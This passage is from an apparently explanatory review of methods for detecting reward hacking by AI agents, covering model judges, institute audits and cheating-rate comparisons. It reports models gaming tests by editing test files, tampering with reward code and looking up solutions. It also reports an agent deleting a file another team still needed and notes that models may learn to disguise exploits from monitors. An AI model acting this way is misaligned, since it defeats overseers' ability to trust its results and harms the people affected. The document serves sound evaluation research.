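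The four strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long transcripts with tool use than on the other collections, mostly because the share of real cases they missed was 25 to 28 points higher. Length may not be the cause, since these two collections also differ from the others in subject and labelling. But they are the closest match to what a coding agent produces in training. The same detectors correctly classified 98% to 100% of cases of tampering with the reward code, but only 54% to 72% of the few cases where a model interfered with the surrounding system, such as a test's time limit.

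*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compared four model judges with people. The judges had a pooled precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.86. They agreed with human labels 88% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 93% of the time. Only two of the judges checked for hacking itself; the other two checked whether a text openly described it.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. A human check that focused on difficult cases included 23 on which the judges agreed, and the person disagreed with both judges on 5 of those.

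Clear-cut cases are easier to judge. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model judge was highly effective on unambiguous programming problems and that hidden extra tests added little. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gives the detector a group of transcripts at once and asks it to pick out the outliers, and Quan and colleagues credit this comparison with better detection.

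The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a similar method in 2025, searching old evaluation logs with a language model and having people confirm each successful cheat. On a benchmark of 498 coding tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests on five without properly fixing the problem. It also edited the test files eight times, which never worked because the scoring system restored them. A reviewer who looked only for successful cheats in passing runs would have missed those attempts. They would earn no reward in training, but they show what the model might exploit if the scoring system stopped restoring the files.

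Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its automatic monitor on cheating cases that people had found, to estimate how many the monitor misses. Because the monitor misses some cases, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes its cheating rates as lower bounds. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

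Cheating rates currently vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker measures the share of runs in which a model cheats, averaged across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

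*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest cheating rate, at 62.8%. A reviewer would notice cheating at that rate in a handful of random runs. At a rate of 0.8%, a random sample of 50 runs would contain no cheating about two-thirds of the time.

### Physical laws and task rules

Checks in these environments share several practical problems with checks on simulated robots. Real exploits can be rare enough for false alarms to outnumber them, so people have to confirm the flags. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) calibrates its judges for language models to a false-positive rate of 5%. When a check feeds into the reward, training can also reward the policy for evading it, and Deng and colleagues warn that intervening in training encourages language models to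 disguise their exploits.

Fixing the environment can work as well for language models as fixing the engine did in the can example. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut exploits by 87.7%, from roughly 6.5% of episodes to 0.8%, without reducing task success.

A simulated can that gains 2.4 joules with no source is a physical violation whatever the policy was told to do. In language-model environments, whether an action is a violation can depend on the task. For example, a web search is ordinary research in one coding task and cheating in another.

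*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of 1,518 individual runs on a set of hacking puzzles. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passing runs involved cheating, often by looking up published solutions. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. These figures aren't directly comparable because the models and denominators differ, but the measured rate can also depend heavily on what the auditor thinks the task permits.

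Instructions affect how models behave as well as what counts as cheating. Kouremetis's measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the prompt explicitly listed forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure, although four models cheated more. A measured rate therefore applies to a particular model and prompt, whereas the wording of a task does not affect whether a simulated peg can pass through steel.

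Intent is even harder to establish. AISI defines cheating as an action that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive. Models that AISI asked about their own cheating described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps because some had misunderstood the task. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of exploit episodes contained an explicit rationale, which suggests that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

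A log of commands may not be enough to review an episode. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The same command would have been correct if nobody had needed the file.

The nearest equivalent to a physical invariant is a shortcut planted by the evaluator. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds such shortcuts into terminal and coding tasks so that a program can detect their use without a judge's opinion. This method detects only planted shortcuts. For others, evaluators can at least list the files, websites and tools that a task permits before reading any transcripts, so that two reviewers apply the same rule.
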